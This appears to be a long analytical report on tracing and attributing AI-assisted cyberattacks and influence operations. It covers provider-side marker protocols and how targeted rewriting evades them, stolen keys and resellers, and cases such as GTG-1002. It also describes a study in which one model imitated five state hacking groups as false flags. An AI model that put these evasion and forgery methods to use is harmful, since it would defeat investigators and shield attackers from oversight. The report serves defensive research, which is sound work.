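Many innocent sessions involve an angry caller, so one such property is not enough to identify the attacker. The authority therefore picks several properties at random from a longer list and keeps the attacker from learning which ones it picked. If the authority plants *k* properties, the provider counts a session as a match when it finds at least *m* of them.

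Suppose the authority plants five properties, each of which occurs by chance in 10% of sessions, independently of the others. The chance that an innocent session has exactly four of them is 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9, or 0.00045. The chance that it has all five is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. Requiring at least four of the five would therefore produce about 4.6 false matches in 10,000 innocent sessions. Planting nine such properties and requiring at least eight would produce fewer than 0.001.

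The tests produced far more false matches than that. Chocron and colleagues tried the protocol in three settings:

- **Conversations:** They generated 200,000 twelve-turn conversations between a person and an agent and rewrote some of the person's messages to carry markers.
- **Web pages:** They put markers into 10,000 real pages, of the kind a scraping agent might collect to personalise scams, and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked pages.
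- **Intrusions:** They had an agent attack 15 small practice websites, each with a hidden piece of text to find, and marked what the sites sent back.

Exact strings worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to remove them. The search found every reference code in the conversations and every random identifier in the practice sites' responses. Marked meaning, tested with five planted properties, gave more mixed results.

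| Setting and rule | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages, 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Intrusions, 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

For web pages, 10.6% is 1,060 false matches in 10,000, more than 200 times the calculated 4.6. One reason is that properties tend to occur together. A page that sells shoes is likely to have a product grid, a cheerful tone and a returns policy, so finding one makes the others more likely. The properties can also be more common than 10%. In the intrusion tests, the classifier found an average of 6.3 of its 28 properties in an unmarked session, or about 22%. If the properties were independent and each appeared at that rate, the four-of-five rule would give roughly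 1% false matches, still well below the measured 3.6%. The 3.6% is a rough figure because it comes from only 150 unmarked sessions.

A stricter rule reduces false matches but makes evasion easier. Under the eight-of-nine rule, an attacker needs to remove only two of the nine markers to escape. Suppose the full list has 30 properties and the attacker suppresses 15 of them everywhere, without knowing which nine the authority chose. The attacker will then escape an eight-of-nine rule about 99% of the time and a five-of-nine rule half the time. The tiny false-match rate in the calculation is therefore useful only against attackers who aren't trying to hide, and an exact string works better against them.

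Chocron and colleagues reduced false matches to about 0.2% for both web pages and conversations by using seven properties for pages and nine for conversations. They still found 77% of the marked pages and 79% of the marked conversations. If 10,000 conversations were active, the provider would get about 20 false matches and, most likely, the right one. Its staff could read all 21 to find the scam. If a million were active, there would be about 2,000 false matches. A match is a good reason for a provider to review a session, but giving a customer's name to the police before that review would be poorly justified.

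### What it costs to evade the markers

The targeted rewriting in the table assumes an attacker who knows the full list of properties and has a model rewrite any it finds. The rewriting worked best on conversations, which are short and carry each property in few places. A web page repeats its purpose in its headings, menus and text, so a rewriter is likely to miss some of these mentions.

Planting more properties helps. With nine in each conversation, the search still found 84.7% of the conversations after targeted rewriting. The rewritten messages were also about twice as long as the originals and had lost more than a quarter of their names and numbers. A fraudster needs such details to know how much the victim can pay and through which bank. In the intrusion tests, the agent solved 46% of the challenges with unaltered input. After targeted rewriting of marked pages, it solved 17% when the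 pages had six properties and 9% when they had seven.

An attacker could instead discard every session that contains suspiciously many properties from the list. But the attacker doesn't know which properties the authority planted, and ordinary conversations contain many of the listed properties by chance. Under the strict rule for conversations, the attacker would have to discard 84% of the unmarked conversations. A fraudster who did this would ignore about five out of six potential victims, so avoiding detection would itself limit the fraud.

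These results are promising, but they come from laboratory tests that used synthetic conversations and an agent running on a small model. The marked web pages and intrusion sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to search, and Chocron and colleagues did not compare samples of equal length. Providers must also keep suitable logs and answer requests honestly for the protocol to work. In the Hugging Face case, a provider that searched only its customers' accounts would have found nothing, because the sessions belonged to OpenAI's own tests.

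### Stolen keys and resellers

Even a correct match to an account may lead to the wrong person. Anthropic lists three things that a thief gains from a stolen API key: something to sell, computing power at someone else's expense, and cover, because the activity is logged under the key owner's account.

Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys during their break-ins and used them to run further attacks. Over about three weeks, they used one key to break into a French retail chain and probe an identity service. GTG-50029, the hacktivist who relied on stolen keys for a month, wrote a scanner that found keys exposed in public software packages and checked that they worked. The tool then switched between the keys, so an investigator who looked at one of these accounts would have seen a real business's normal requests mixed with part of an attack.

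Grouping accounts by similar activity can help here, because a thief who changes keys rarely changes everything else. If the same unusual instructions appear in the accounts of a design studio, a dentist and a software company, a single intruder is a more likely explanation than the three working together. Network addresses may also distinguish the thief's requests from the owner's. In the Rotterdam case, the provider's logs would include requests from a server in Finland that the studio in Ohio had never used, and investigators could then approach the company that rents out the server. The studio can also help by working out where its key leaked.

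Fraudulent resellers also make tracing harder. They buy stolen keys and login sessions in bulk, sell cheap access to AI models, and replace each key when it stops working. Many unrelated buyers may share one stolen account, and one buyer's requests may be spread over dozens of accounts. Only the reseller knows who sent each request, and it is unlikely to keep orderly records that police could use.

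Buyers of resold access may not know which model they are using. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold discounted access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also installed software that stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which it sold to other resellers. A suspect who truthfully admits paying for Claude could therefore lead investigators to Anthropic, which would have no record of the requests.

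### Several models, or none with a log

Attackers can also divide the work among providers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect this to become a serious obstacle, because no single company will see enough of the attack to recognise it. One model might write a harmless-looking program to list files, another might translate the stolen documents, and neither request would stand out. An authority using the marker protocol can send its request to several providers at once, but a match identifies only the model that read the marked content, and the account used to plan the attack may be with another provider.

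Open-weight models leave the largest gap in tracing. Many people run them through hosting companies that log requests by account, much as OpenAI or Anthropic would, but an attacker who runs the model privately leaves no such log. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from their protocol, arguing that even malicious operators prefer hosted models, which are more convenient and more capable.

That reasonably describes many attackers, but investigators cannot count on it. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their safeguards blocked the malicious code in its logs. It then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours, when this would usually have taken days. An attacker can use the same kind of model just as privately, and better logging by commercial providers may lead careful attackers to do so. Investigators then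 have to rely on evidence from the victim's systems and from the attacker's rented servers, domain names and payments.

### Identifiers for agents

Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest instead that agents identify themselves. Each agent would carry a lasting, cryptographically verifiable credential, and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, would log it whenever the agent connected. If something went wrong, the operators would have a record to follow without planting anything. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to encourage or require these operators to adopt the system, and to agree on common standards before companies settle on incompatible ones.

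Criminals can decline to identify their agents. They can also steal a legitimate agent's credential, as they now steal API keys, or have their own agents pose as people using browsers. Identifiers would still help when honest operators make mistakes, such as misconfiguring a price-monitoring agent so that it floods a website with requests. They would also make unidentified agents more conspicuous wherever most legitimate agents carry a credential. A water company could block unidentified agents from its control systems, but an online shop that blocked them would turn away customers.

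The loss of privacy falls mainly on people who comply. If a person's agent shows the same identifier everywhere, the sites it visits can combine their records and learn which clinics it contacted, what it bought and which political groups it read about. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend research into privacy-preserving technology and preparations for matching identifiers across organisations. These aims conflict, because the matching that helps an investigator follow a hostile agent would also let someone follow everyone else's agents.

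Chocron and colleagues' protocol avoids a permanent trail, because ordinary users do not have to register and the provider searches only a short period on request. But a government could misuse it by placing markers on a dissident website and asking providers whose agents had read them. Chocron and colleagues propose limiting requests to authorised parties and keeping records for audit, but these safeguards help only if providers refuse requests without a legitimate basis, including those from governments.

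The case for identifiers is fairly strong for critical infrastructure, where operators already restrict who may connect and few people have a private reason to send an AI agent to a power station. On the open web, identifiers would expose many honest users, and the attackers investigators most want to find would be the least likely to use them.

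## Linking an intrusion to a known group or state

A provider's logs may lead only to the victim of a stolen key, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no provider log. Investigators then compare the intrusion with attacks they have already studied. If they find the same servers, code or habits, they may be able to link the intrusion to a known group, and sometimes to a state.

Many analysts organise this comparison with the Diamond Model, which Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz published in 2013. It describes each step of an intrusion as an adversary using a capability (tools and techniques) over some infrastructure (such as servers, domain names and email accounts) against a victim. These four features are drawn as the corners of a diamond.

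Analysts start from a corner they know and work towards the others. The freight company in Rotterdam is the victim, and its logs contain the address of the server in Finland. The address alone does not identify the attacker, but a security firm with many customers might discover that someone used the same server to break into a shipping insurer in Antwerp two weeks earlier and left a program behind. That program might match one used in earlier attacks by a group the firm already tracks.

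The model also separates the adversary's operator from its customer, the party that benefits. In Rotterdam, the operator is the contractor's 23-year-old employee and the customer is the ministry. Servers and code are mostly evidence about the operator, while the choice of victims is often the best evidence about the customer.

Each of these links can mislead. A hosting company may rent the same server to somebody else a month later, and criminals sell each other code. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* (2026) describes groups that pass their access to a victim's network on to other groups. Clues from the break-in then lead to the first group, even if the second one stole the data. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a skilled and patient group of attackers, usually one with state backing.)

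### WhisperGate

Good attributions often start out incomplete. On 13 January 2022, six weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion, a program called WhisperGate destroyed data at several Ukrainian organisations. It displayed a ransom note but could not restore the files, so Microsoft concluded the ransom demand was a disguise. Two days after the attack, Microsoft published a description of the program. The company had found no notable link to any group it knew, and gave the activity a temporary label, DEV-0586.

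Others were quicker to name suspects. A senior Ukrainian security official said that a group linked to Belarusian intelligence might have defaced government websites in the same wave of attacks, and Ukraine's government soon blamed Russia. In May 2022, Britain said that Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, was almost certainly involved.

By June 2023, Microsoft had seen much more of the group's work. It renamed the group Cadet Blizzard and linked it to the GRU, but treated it as separate from the two GRU groups Microsoft already tracked. It also judged that at least one private Russian company had supported the group. In September 2024, the United States and its allies named the GRU's Unit 29155, and US prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers and a civilian.

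Attribution took 32 months to move from a cluster of activity to named people. If Microsoft had insisted on a match to a known group in January 2022, it might have chosen the wrong unit of the right state: Sandworm, a GRU group with a long record of destructive attacks on Ukraine. The temporary label let defenders start looking for the malware at once, and Microsoft did not have to retract anything later.

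### Olympic Destroyer

Attackers sometimes plant evidence that points to another group. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a program that researchers named Olympic Destroyer wiped the organisers' computers. It took down the Wi-Fi and the official website, and some spectators could not print their tickets. Within days, researchers had found similarities to North Korean, Chinese and Russian malware.

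The best of these clues pointed to North Korea. When Microsoft's programming tools build a Windows program, they add a hidden block of data, the Rich header, that lists the tools and their versions. One of Olympic Destroyer's wiping components had exactly the same Rich header as malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. The security company Kaspersky found no other file in its collection with that header.

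Kaspersky's researchers then compared the header with the rest of the program. The header listed tools from the 1990s, but the code referred to a Microsoft component that did not exist when those tools came out. Somebody must have copied the header from the Lazarus malware.

This discovery removed the best evidence against North Korea but didn't identify anyone else. Michael Matonis, an analyst at the security company FireEye, made more progress by connecting the attack's infrastructure to a domain name that hackers had used in 2016 against election boards in two US states. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, known as Sandworm, over Olympic Destroyer and other attacks. The prosecutors said the attackers had deliberately imitated Lazarus's code.

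An attacker can copy another group's header in minutes, but making it consistent with the code, the servers and the choice of victim takes much longer. Analysts therefore look for contradictions between clues, especially when one clue seems unusually good.

### How AI affects the clues

AI has weakened evidence from tools and techniques more than other evidence used for attribution. Analysts compare code because programmers tend to reuse their own work. A group that has a model rewrite its malware for each victim reuses less code, so analysts may mistake one group for several. They may also mistake several groups for one if those groups use the same public framework, such as PentAGI. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google saw PentAGI and CAIRN, another open-source framework, in activity against a US aerospace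 organisation and organisations across Asia.

Many techniques were already poor evidence of who carried out an attack, because so many attackers use them. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps a catalogue of techniques called ATT&CK, with a page for each well-documented group. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared the catalogue with the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. About 65% had used Claude to disguise files or code. If a state group did this in every attack, and 65% of the other suspects did it too, finding disguised code would multiply the odds that the group was responsible by only about 1.5 (1 ÷ 0.65).

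Using many techniques no longer singles out a state group either. The median account in the study used 16 techniques. GTG-1002, an espionage group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, used 30, fewer than several accounts that Guru and colleagues rated low-risk. The study was designed to measure risk rather than identify attackers, but these figures support Anthropic's later claim that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack.

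Evidence from infrastructure has remained more useful. In the Russian espionage operation GTG-20006, described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, AI agents chose and registered domain names and set up the servers that sent deceptive emails. Automating this work lets a group discard its infrastructure more often. But somebody still has to pay for the infrastructure, and an automated routine may configure every server with the same unusual settings, which analysts can search for.

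When a person chooses the victims, the choice is still good evidence of who is behind the attack. But if an agent attacks every website that runs a certain vulnerable program, the list of victims mainly shows who uses that program. Investigators can learn more from which victims a human operator spent time on and what the operator took.

### One model imitating five groups

If AI can produce any technique on request, it might also copy a particular group's habits. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had one model imitate five state-backed groups: the Russian groups APT28, APT29 (Midnight Blizzard) and APT44 (Sandworm), the Chinese group APT41, and Lazarus.

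For each group, Claude Opus 4.6 received a prompt based on the group's ATT&CK page and attacked two simulated networks. One imitated a technology company with about 20 computers. The other imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency, with about 15 computers behind much stricter internal barriers. An AI defender had a 30-minute head start. In half the runs the defender was also Claude Opus 4.6, and in the other half a smaller model made by the security company Alias Robotics. Testing every combination of the five groups, two networks and two defenders took 20 runs of about six hours each.

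All ten attacks on the company's network succeeded, each taking over between 2 and 12 computers. The ten attacks on the second network failed or ended in stalemate, usually so early that the model had little chance to imitate anyone. Balassone and colleagues therefore measured the match on the company's network.

| Imitated group | Techniques observed | Of these, on the group's ATT&CK profile | Share |
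|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that analysts could plausibly mistake the imitations for the real groups, and that anyone with access to a model can now run a false-flag operation. The percentages alone don't establish that, because many techniques appear in several groups' profiles, just as most burglars wear gloves and work at night. To look like APT29 in particular, an attack has to match APT29's profile clearly better than it matches the other four groups' profiles.

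The details of the runs give some reason to doubt that it would. All 20 attacks began with the same three techniques: scanning the network, looking for available services and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the model took over Velociraptor, a program the defenders used to manage their computers, although none of the profiles had told it to.

The attacks differed more in their later stages. Balassone and colleagues treat "pass-the-hash", in which an attacker logs in with a stolen scrambled password without unscrambling it, as distinctive of the APT28 runs. But their results also list it for the imitations of APT41, APT44 and Lazarus.

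Balassone and colleagues also write that the agents' footprints "bear little resemblance" to the groups they were imitating. Although 55 to 80% of what the model did was in the group's profile, it used only 4 to 34% of the profile's techniques that were possible on these networks. An analyst who knew the real group well would notice how many were missing.

Some of the missing parts are the ones that analysts rely on most. The model did not write custom malware, encrypt its control channels, destroy evidence or use phishing to gain access. It had no servers that had been used in earlier attacks, and the researchers had chosen its victims. It therefore imitated only part of one corner of the diamond and none of the other three. The forgers of Olympic Destroyer were better at imitating code, and Kaspersky still detected the forgery within a month.

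The experiment has other limits. No human analyst tried to identify the attackers. Only one model carried out the attacks, and that model also drafted each list of techniques, which a person then checked. Nearly all the evidence comes from one agent framework, though an early check with a different framework gave similar results for APT28 and APT29. Most of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which built the attack framework and sells AI security tools, and another works for the company that supplied the simulated networks. The paper declares no competing interests, but both companies benefit if customers think AI attackers are formidable.

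Still, the experiment shows that a prompt can now produce a list of techniques that mostly matches a state group's public profile. Attribution based only on such a list was never strong and is now close to worthless, but attribution that also draws on private malware or servers used in earlier attacks is weakened much less.

### What AI users leave behind

Attackers who use AI also create evidence that earlier attackers did not, because an agent has to keep notes to work for days on end. GTG-1002 had Claude record in files which services it had found, which passwords it had stolen and how far each attack had got, so that another operator could take over. Investigators who obtain an attacker's server may find such notes in plain language, including what the attacker was looking for.

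Operators who use AI can still be careless. A French speaker known as "frkoo", one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates who used Claude, ran ten cloud servers that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys. According to Anthropic, frkoo exposed the address of one of their servers, several access tokens for Telegram bots, and a relay server whose password was in the code. They also uploaded material to a public website directly from a victim's network. Each of these mistakes gives investigators a lead, as do the operator's two other aliases.

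The AI tools an attacker uses can be evidence of who they are. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) reports that Earth Krahang, a China-aligned group, installed the AI coding tool Trae on a server it used to control its attacks. Trae's developer, ByteDance, is Chinese, but people in many countries use the tool, so its presence is weak evidence of nationality. Any conversations left in the tool would be more useful evidence.

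A forger could plant this evidence too. A model can write convincing notes in Russian about a deadline at a Moscow ministry as easily as it writes malware, and with fewer mistakes than a human forger who knows little Russian. Investigators therefore need to check files from an attacker's server against records the attacker could not edit, such as the model provider's logs. The attacker chooses what to type but cannot later change what the provider recorded or when.

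### GTG-1002 and the missing evidence

The best-known and most disputed attribution based on a provider's logs is Anthropic's, published in November 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described attacks on about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that the operators were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002.

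Anthropic's full 13-page report repeated the accusation without giving a reason. It contained no indicators of compromise, and the tools it described were mostly open-source programs that anyone can download. *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, noted that Anthropic had not disclosed how it identified the hackers. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, one security consultant complained that the report gave defenders no indicator or "attribution hint".

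*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that published indicators help other victims recognise the same campaign. Outside analysts could also have compared the indicators with those from earlier Chinese operations and judged for themselves whether they matched.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied to the critics in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to give them to the general public. He also described some of the evidence against China:

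- The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups.
- Its targets closely matched what China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted.
- It mostly worked from 9am to 6pm, took weekends off and seemed to do nothing on a Chinese holiday.

Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

The working hours are more informative than they would be for a fully automated attack, because people had to approve several steps in each campaign. China shares its time zone with Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia, but the holiday narrows down the location. Employees of a private contractor also keep office hours, so the schedule is evidence of where the operators lived, not of who employed them. The case for state sponsorship depends on the targets and above all on overlaps with earlier groups, and the public cannot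 check those overlaps.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that some aspects of the intrusion didn't fit a Chinese group interested only in espionage. Chinese state hackers could have used a private model instead of Claude, whose American developer was likely to notice them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. That is possible, but the group in Hunan also used Claude while conducting espionage, and convenience is enough to explain both cases.

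Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said he was not familiar with the specifics, called such accusations groundless and said China opposes hacking (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). The denial is not much use as evidence, since a government would probably issue it whether or not the accusation was true. But Anthropic had published nothing specific for China to rebut.

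Other descriptions of the group are more cautious. MITRE calls it a "likely China nexus espionage actor", and "nexus" can cover looser ties than sponsorship. In September 2026, Anthropic itself called the operation "a suspected state-sponsored campaign". "Suspected" is a weaker claim than "high confidence", though Anthropic may just have chosen its words less carefully the second time.

Anthropic is probably right that the operators worked in China, and its claim about the state is plausible. It saw evidence that none of its critics had seen. But it also misreported some of its own data. It first gave the attack's peak speed as thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the day after the announcement to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Readers without access to the shared indicators can rely on the attribution only as far as they trust the company.

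### Attributions that stop short of a sponsor

Anthropic was more cautious about GTG-20006, although it published more evidence. It named the group's malware, listed indicators and identified one operator, a Russian speaker with the handle "JackPoterz". Microsoft had already described part of the operation in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch, so a second company has data to check Anthropic's account against.

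The targets are the strongest evidence of a link to the Russian state. The group went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and spent several days taking apart the software of a drone's vision system. It broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used guest records to pick out people connected with Ukraine. It also tried to take over the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. A criminal might want some of this material, but it is hard to think of a customer other than the Russian state that would want all of it.

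The match with Midnight Blizzard, which the United States and Britain attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service in 2021, is harder to judge because Anthropic does not say which features matched. A reader can therefore be more confident that the operation served Russia than that this group carried it out. The state was also easier to identify than the unit in the case of WhisperGate in early 2022.

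Anthropic identified two undergraduates in GTG-10007, the operation in Hunan, but did not identify a sponsor. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. The group targeted about 50 organisations, scouted foreign government networks and found previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

Some of the evidence suggests that the group worked for the state. Its agents collected public documents on subjects such as US military contracts, and another program scored them and summarised them in the style of an intelligence report. But the operators did all their own hands-on work against victims inside China, which would be an odd priority for a foreign espionage service. They may have been contractors practising on domestic targets, or students who hoped that a collection of working exploits would get them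 hired. Anthropic was right not to name a sponsor. The summaries went to an online portal, and a list of who logged in to read them might show who the group worked for.

Google had less evidence for attribution in the case it reported in November 2026. According to Otto, Google Threat Intelligence Group found a system, which it named exploit_agent, that compares widely used software before and after a security update. The system identifies the flaw the update fixed, writes an attack for it and launches that attack at sites that have not yet updated. Google believes this was the first cyberattack in which no human took part at any stage of the intrusion, so investigators have no pattern of approvals for estimating anyone's working hours.

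Google described the attackers as Russian-speaking but named no group or state. It relied on Russian comments in the code, including an instruction in a settings file to enter API keys there and not in a chat. That sounds like advice from an AI coding assistant. If a model did write the comment, it probably used Russian because the user was typing in Russian. But people speak Russian in Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Israel and many other countries, and anyone can ask a model for Russian comments.

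The other clues don't do much to narrow down who was responsible. Data on the attackers' server came from French media, entertainment and education websites, which might interest a state or a criminal equally. One of the scripts deleted back doors that rival attackers had left on hacked websites, a common practice among criminals competing for the same machines. The settings file may offer a better lead. If investigators recovered API keys from it, the model providers could look up the accounts, though the keys might be stolen.

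## Linking an influence operation to its sponsor

An influence operation may consist entirely of posts that anyone has the right to publish, whereas an intrusion is illegal whoever carries it out. Investigators of an influence operation therefore have to show that one group runs the accounts, that it hides its identity, and that a particular sponsor directs or pays it.

Coordination is often the easiest to establish, because accounts reveal it when they post the same text within minutes of each other. A false name or address is good evidence of concealment. Direction and payment are harder to establish, because the evidence is usually in contracts, bank transfers and private messages.

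OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who wrote articles about African politics. Many appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of Godsin in Norwegian research records, and his author photo also appeared on a St Petersburg law student's profile, which is strong evidence that the real author's identity was being concealed. The user also pasted in Russian-language edits and instructions that they said came from their manager, so somebody else was probably directing the work. But OpenAI did not identify the manager's employer or a client.

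### Types of evidence

*Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) sorts the evidence by type and by who can obtain it. Microsoft's *MTAC Attribution Model for Influence* (2024) borrows its categories.

| Evidence | Open sources | Private company data | Secret intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Website ownership, internet addresses, business ties | Data from a platform's internal systems | Intercepted signals, company data obtained by warrant |
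| Behavioural | Posting patterns, shares, links between accounts | The same, plus closed groups and private accounts | The same, plus intercepted messages and informants |
| Contextual | Content, language, political timing, who benefits | The same, plus data on earlier operations | The same, plus classified political assessments |

Pamment and Smith add a legal and ethical assessment of whether naming someone is proportionate and what might follow. This assessment affects how an attribution is worded. A platform that worries about access to a country's market may write "individuals associated with" a government even when its evidence supports a stronger claim. Readers cannot tell whether such a phrase reflects weak evidence or commercial caution.

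Outside researchers seldom see the technical data. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations. Only 19 made their own attribution, 26 cited someone else's, and ten added evidence to an existing one. Much of the underlying data came from Twitter and Facebook, which rarely released it. Several reports that name the same sponsor may therefore all depend on one platform's judgement.

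### Why agreement with a state is weak evidence

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's foreign service, classifies channels by their connection to a state:

- **Official state channels**, such as an embassy's account, speak openly for the state.
- **State-controlled outlets**, such as the Russian broadcaster RT, are also open about the connection.
- **State-linked channels** have a connection to the state that they do not disclose.
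- **State-aligned channels** behave in ways that fit a state's operations, but investigators have not established a direct link.

EEAS (2026) mapped about 3,000 of the channels most active in foreign influence operations in 2025. It classed 86% of them as state-aligned in one passage and 91% in another. It recorded 540 incidents, attributing 29% to Russia and 6% to China and leaving 65% unattributed.

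Some state-aligned channels are probably secretly run by states. Others may belong to contractors, people seeking advertising money, or people who sincerely agree with Moscow or Beijing. The category helps investigators decide which channels to examine, but it does not establish who runs them.

Shared behaviour can be much better evidence than shared opinion that an account belongs to an influence operation. Suppose 1,000 accounts complain that data centres raise electricity bills, and 20 of them belong to a Chinese operation. On that evidence alone, any one of these accounts has a 2% chance of being part of the operation. Now suppose investigators find 20 accounts that were created in the same week and post the same cartoons. If 18 of them belong to the operation, the chance for any account in this smaller group is 90%.

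Asking who benefits has the same weakness, because many people may benefit from a message they had no part in spreading. Pamment and Smith also warn that an operator can design a campaign to look like someone else's.

In *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026) tested the framework on posts that accused Ukraine's leaders of corruption. They described Russia's role using a scale by the security scholar Jason Healey. In a "state-shaped" operation, third parties are in control with some state support. In a "state-coordinated" one, the state coordinates those third parties, often secretly. Further up the scale, the state orders the operation or carries it out itself.

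Smith and colleagues analyzed more than 130,000 messages from the second half of 2023, including 86 clusters of related posts. They identified 462 sources affiliated with Russia and 223 bots, and concluded with high confidence that the campaign was "state-shaped to state-coordinated".

Some of the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The analysts had selected the clusters partly because they repeated pro-Kremlin narratives, which made a match with Russian state messaging likely. Smith and colleagues still counted that match as evidence of Russia's role. The near-simultaneous posts and the instructions from a group called the Digital Army of Russia are better evidence, but they mainly show coordination among pro-Russian accounts. Smith and colleagues had no contracts or payment records. It is reasonable to call the operation "state-shaped", but less certain that it was "state-coordinated".

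### A Chinese operation's status reports

Model providers can sometimes see an operation's internal documents, which outside researchers lack. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

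OpenAI linked the account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had also asked ChatGPT to edit reports on many other "cyber special operations", most of them against Chinese dissidents. OpenAI then searched the internet for the activity these reports described.

| The user's description | What OpenAI found in public | What remained unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The operation launched a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont" against Takaichi | The hashtag, with matching memes, on several sites from late October 2025 | Who ran each account |
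| Teams built a site exposing more than 20 dissidents, called "pro-Japan exhibition hall" | A site with that exact name in its logo, which OpenAI had linked to a Chinese operation in 2024 | Which unit built it |
| Operators spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian | A 2023 news report of such posts, and an X account that posted an obituary that August | Whether the operation ran that account |
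| Thousands of abusive complaints led X to restrict the account of Hui Bo, a government critic | The account was restricted | Whether the operators sent the complaints, and whether these caused the restriction |
| One province had 300 operators, and other provinces had similar teams | No independent count | The number of staff |

The hashtag is the best match. It was rare and written in slightly unnatural Japanese, so two groups were unlikely to invent it independently. In November, accounts began posting the same memes with a more idiomatic version, and one YouTube channel used both versions. The user is unlikely to have seen someone else's hashtag and claimed credit for it, because they had asked for help with a similar plan two weeks earlier and few people ever saw the posts.

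The evidence for a nationwide programme is weaker because much of it comes from one person's reports, and employees may exaggerate to their superiors. But this user also recorded failures. Of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments. Someone who wanted only to impress a superior would probably have left that out.

Earlier cases also support the link to law enforcement. In 2023, Meta attributed Spamouflage, a long-running pro-Chinese network, to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. The "exhibition hall" site belonged to that network. US prosecutors accused Chinese police officers of similar harassment the same year. OpenAI does not explain how it connected this particular user to law enforcement, so readers must take that link on trust. They have better reason to accept that the Takaichi campaign took place, because they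 can compare the user's description with public posts.

Other claims in the reports cannot be checked from public posts. For example, the user wrote that operators had posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident. The dissident might be able to confirm this, and a platform might hold a forged US court document that the reports also mention, but OpenAI had access to neither the dissident nor the document.

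### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described operators who prompted ChatGPT in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told it to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. Many of the comments promoted the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be an expert community based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia.

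The institute's website was less carefully prepared, and ChatGPT had not written its articles. One article called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours, and "svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. An English or German speaker is unlikely to have chosen that word, so the text was probably machine-translated from a Slavic language.

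OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to the site's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration carried the name and photo of an Australian professor of food chemistry.

The mistranslation suggests a Slavic-speaking author but does not identify a country. The prompts are evidence of deliberate concealment, and OpenAI judged that the accounts very likely originated in Russia. One operator also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at audiences in Germany, the United States and other countries, which connects the institute to a wider set of channels. The operator repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of the channels' activity, which suggests that someone who read Russian was following their progress.

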